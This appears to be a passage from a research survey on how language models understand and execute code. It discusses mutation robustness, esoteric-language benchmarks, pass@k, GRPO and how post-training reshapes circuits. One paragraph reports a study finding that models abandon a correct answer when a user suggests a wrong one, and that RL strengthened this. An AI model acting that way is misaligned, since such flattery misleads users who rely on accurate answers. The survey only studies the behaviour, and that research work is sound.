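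The opposite approach is to rewrite a program without changing what it does, so a system that applies the rules should give the same answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, made five such edits to two sets of Python programs, CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench consists of solutions to contest problems. The table gives the percentage of programs whose output the two strongest models predicted correctly.

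| Edit | GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.2, CRUXEval | Gemini 3, CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 76.8 |
| Rename variables | 98.5 | 68.1 | 87.0 | 66.2 |
| Turn `n == 0` into `0 == n` | 81.0 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
| Exchange the `if` and `else` parts | 78.3 | 71.4 | 52.9 | 41.2 |
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | 72.4 | 55.3 | 42.2 | 29.1 |
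| Write out a loop's last repetitions | 29.0 | 29.6 | 23.0 | 24.4 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska interpret the drops of up to 70 points as a lack of stable reasoning about semantics, but the largest drops may come from how the programs were counted. When they wrote out the last repetitions of a loop in LiveCodeBench programs, the five best models, whose original scores ranged from 48% to 100%, each kept between 29% and 32% of their original score. We would expect this if only about three programs in ten had a suitable loop, the rest were counted as failures, and the edit didn't affect the models' performance. The same problem could affect the other edits that need a particular kind of statement.

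Renaming is more informative because almost every program has variables. It hardly affected GPT-5.2 but lowered Gemini 3's score by 32 points on LiveCodeBench and 11 on CRUXEval. But Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was the fragile model when they renamed variables or rewrote the code. The researchers made up to two versions of a program for each edit, so a model may have had two chances to get it right, which could hide some of the harm. Names still seem to affect some strong models' predictions, by an amount that depends on the test.

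In one example, Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller model, had to predict the result of a function that adds numbers to a collection called `arr` until the collection reaches a given size. The model first counted one pass too many through the loop, but it corrected itself when the researchers told it the answer was wrong. When they renamed `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, the model still gave a wrong answer after five rounds of feedback.

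Programming experts also read the models' explanations for their correct answers on the original LiveCodeBench programs. They found flawed reasoning behind 55% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model, but only 0.2% of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. LiveCodeBench came out in 2024, so the two newer models may have trained on it, but their explanations almost always described the programs' steps correctly.

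### Languages that hardly anyone uses

A model has fewer usage patterns to rely on in a language with little published code. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages, which people invented as curiosities or jokes. The prompt included documentation for the language, and a program had to pass all six tests for its problem. The table shows each language's best score across all models and five prompting methods, and the number of GitHub repositories tagged with its name.

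| Language | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The highest score in an esoteric language was 11.2% (nine of 80 problems), in Befunge-98, where programs run in different directions across a grid. GPT-5.4 reached that score with up to five attempts and feedback from running its code. Showing the models three solved examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

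Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to the models' unfamiliarity with the languages. That is probably part of the explanation, since the models had the documentation and could solve the same problems in Python. But these languages are also hard to write by design. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which work on a row of numbered cells. This program adds the number in the current cell to the next one:

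```
[->+<]
```

The brackets repeat what is inside them until the current cell is zero. Each repetition subtracts one, moves right, adds one and moves back. In Python, the same program would be `b = b + a` followed by `a = 0`. Adding two numbers that a user types in takes much more code, because Brainfuck reads one character at a time and the program has to convert the digits into numbers.

A person could learn all eight rules in a few minutes and still be unable to write a sorting program, so the models' low scores don't show that they failed to understand the rules. The scores also don't closely follow the amount of available code. The models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many repositories.

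The low scores aren't limited to old systems, since the newest models in the study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from 2026. But to test whether models can apply unfamiliar rules, researchers should put the documentation in the prompt and ask what short programs in these languages do. That would separate following the rules from the much harder task of designing a program with them.

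## How much of this knowledge comes from next-token prediction and how much from later training?

Othello-GPT, the robot model and the model that followed chains of assignments all started with random parameters and learned only by predicting the next token. The researchers also knew everything in the training text, so it is clear where these models' abilities came from. But a commercial coding assistant has gone through several kinds of training. If a reasoning model handles swapped operators well, that ability may come from next-token prediction, from later training with rewards, or from both.

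### What later training consists of

Developers call the first, general round of next-token training pretraining. Many then add mid-training, which continues on selected text with more mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as the typical amount. Post-training for a coding model usually combines instruction tuning, on requests and replies, with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for passing tests. Language models write many of the instruction-tuning examples. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes one method in which a model receives real open-source code and writes a matching instruction.

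All of these stages except RL normally use next-token prediction, so knowledge learned through prediction may come from a stage after pretraining. After its general pretraining, for example, Code World Model learned from execution traces by predicting tokens.

A common form of RL, called GRPO, has the model write several programs for the same task. Program i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure then computes

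```
Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the rewards ) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

and makes programs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one program in eight passes, its A is 2.65 and the others each get −0.38. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) therefore calls basic competence a prerequisite, because a model that can't write valid code would receive nothing but zeros.

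Because of this dependence, a model's performance can't be split neatly into a share from pretraining and a share from RL. Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time after pretraining and 60% after RL, but would never solve it with RL alone. Leaving out RL lowers the success rate by 55 percentage points and leaving out pretraining lowers it by 60, which adds up to more than the model's whole score. Researchers have therefore mostly asked the narrower question of whether RL adds solutions that a model couldn't find before or only makes existing ones more likely.

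### Counting solutions with pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent tries solves a task. If each try succeeds with probability p,

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A base model that solves a task in 5% of tries has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If RL raises its pass@1 to 60%, a twelvefold increase, its pass@64 rises by less than four percentage points. The model becomes far more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though the base model could already solve the task.

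Researchers don't know p, so they generate n programs, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of those:

```
estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. Pass@k suits code well because a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck. But a language model gives every token some probability, so with enough tries it would write any program. Pass@k is therefore informative only for a realistic number of tries.

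### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL. The table follows the base model Qwen2.5-7B as they trained it on 2,000 mathematics problems.

| RL steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
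|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to solve a problem on one try, but slightly reduced the share of problems it could solve in 256 tries. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, since base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

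For code, the researchers compared Coder-R1, trained with RL on 12,000 programming problems, with the model it started from. Of about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, both models could solve 19, only the starting model could solve another four, and only Coder-R1 could solve one more. These numbers are small, and the starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show how much of the skill came from pretraining.

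Yue and colleagues conclude that RL does not extend a model's reasoning beyond the limits of its base model. In their tests, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did raise pass@k at large k. Such distillation normally uses next-token prediction, so the source of the text may matter more than whether the training uses prediction or rewards.

Other researchers argue that RL can add solutions if it runs longer or uses less familiar tasks. ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported gains on puzzles that the starting model did badly on. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on code with an invented programming language based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by their coloured tapes. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test tasks in 128 tries each. Ordinary RL also failed, because no program ever earned a reward.

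The researchers then gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, under 1% of its programs passed every test. Its accuracy then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all the test tasks.

The starting model's 12,800 failed tries don't prove that it had no chance of finding a solution, since its average success rate could still have been about one in 4,000. But a model that goes from that rate to near-certain success has, for any practical purpose, gained a new ability. Partial credit may help less with ordinary programming problems. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), it sped up early training but gave a lower pass@k at large k than rewarding only complete solutions.

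In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what data the models had learned from. RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of this length. When they used RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points on problems longer than those in pretraining.

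Pretraining still limited what RL could achieve. When problems about a new subject made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, RL failed to extend the model's skill to that subject, but 1% was enough. These were not programming tasks, but the result is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found on familiar benchmarks and what Sun and colleagues found with an invented language.

### What the 2026 studies add

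In the preprint *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) questioned the statistics behind the dispute by testing whether models trained with RL really fall behind their starting models as k, the number of attempts per problem, increases. Of nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one narrowly met his criterion for falling behind, and it no longer did after he corrected for the number of tests. But some of his tests had little power to detect a small loss.

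Answer length also affects the comparison, because starting models often write longer answers and a tight limit cuts more of them off before they finish. With a generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their starting models at large k, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. One of the smaller models, ProRL's, gained 11.4 percentage points at one try but lost 2.1 at 128, so longer training had not prevented it from losing some solutions.

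The average hides large differences between problems. The starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 tries. After ProRL's training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Yang attributes the loss at large k to the 2% to 3% of problems on which a model settles on the same wrong answer. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that when problems need sufficiently different strategies, any update that raises average pass@1 makes success less likely on at least one of them. This trade-off disappears if one strategy is best for every problem.

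The results on code are mixed:

- On 542 short Python problems, Yang found that both smaller models improved at one try, with no clear loss at up to 64. When he cut the answer limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,000, both did worse than their starting model at every k.
- *LUMOS* (2026) compares versions of OLMo 2 13B trained with instruction tuning and with RL. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, they scored 44.8% and 45.3% at one try, but 59.0% and 54.4% at eight. *LUMOS* counts these as unseen tasks, so RL directly on code might help more.
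- In *RLPF* (2026), rewarding correct programs raised Qwen3-32B's score for correctness on a code benchmark from 11.1% to 50.0%. This is a large gain, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model could already have solved the same tasks with more tries.

RL seems mainly to make models more reliable on familiar kinds of problems. It can also help them find new solutions when a task is just beyond their current ability, or when partial credit leads them towards an answer.

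### The same circuit, used better

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compares the mechanisms inside a model before and after further training, using a task similar to looking up a variable. The prompt says what is in each of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the".

Researchers found that a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model Llama-7B was enough to do the task. Some heads find the position of the right object and pass it to the end of the prompt, where other heads use it to fetch the object. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three versions of the model that had been trained further, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average.

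| Model | Further training | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with few parameters changed | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all parameters trained | 82% | 72% |

Training Llama-7B on arithmetic improved its ability to keep track of boxes, a task on which guessing would score 14%. Most of that ability still came from the circuit Llama-7B already had. The arithmetic models' own circuits had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. When the researchers copied the output of the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to that model's level. Further training had therefore improved an existing method and added more heads that did the same jobs.

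Those models learned from examples rather than rewards. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of RL and distillation on mathematics. The researchers ran each base model alongside its reasoning version. When the two predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's hidden state to choose one of 5 to 15 vectors and added it to the base model's hidden state. Each vector encouraged a kind of step, such as checking a result.

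This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap for models trained with RL, but only 11% for distilled models. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows. The base model still needed the reasoning model to decide when to use them, so it couldn't have reached these scores by itself.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction computed from a base model's hidden states that made the reasoning version of the model go back and reconsider its work when added to it, but did not do so when added to the base model. A representation can therefore exist before post-training without having the same effect on the output as it does afterward.

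Later training can strengthen harmful habits as well as useful skills. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examined successive stages of training to study why models abandon a right answer when a user suggests a wrong one. The attention heads involved already existed in base models, and about 200 ordinary examples of assistant replies were enough to make a base model behave this way in conversation. The final RL stage strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, swapping the attention patterns of six layers between the pre-RL and post-RL versions moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way from one version's level to the other's.

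Post-training also appears to create new mechanisms. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that specialised attention heads emerge during both instruction tuning and RL. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that a model kept 68% of the heads in its original circuit after RL, compared with 52% after training on examples. But these circuits contain about half of the model's heads, so random circuits of the same sizes would overlap with the original by about 51% and 46%, respectively. The overlap is therefore well above chance after RL but only slightly above it after training on examples.

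None of these comparisons follows a circuit for running code from a base model through training on test results. They make it plausible that post-training builds on what a coding model learned from prediction, but they don't measure how much post-training adds.

### What outsiders can't determine about closed models

For most closed models, outsiders can use only the finished product, so they can't measure the base model's pass@k or compare its circuits with those of the final version. Turning off the product's reasoning doesn't recover the base model, because the parameters still reflect all of its training.

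Suppose a closed model correctly runs programs with swapped operators. It could have learned this from execution traces in its pretraining text, from worked solutions written by another model, or from rewards for correct answers. All three could produce the same outputs, so testing the outputs alone cannot show which one the model learned from.

A model called a "base model" may already have had training beyond its initial pretraining. The study of GPU programs calls GPT-5 a base model, although GPT-5 had already been through post-training. Even a model without post-training may have gone through mid-training on text chosen to prepare it for RL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that the same RL method greatly improved Qwen but failed on Llama, and attributes the difference to their mid-training.

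Access to a model's parameters solves only part of the problem, because the contents of large pretraining datasets are generally unknown, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Developers could publish their training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. To measure what one kind of data contributed, they would also have to train a comparable model without it, as Meta did on a smaller scale with execution traces.
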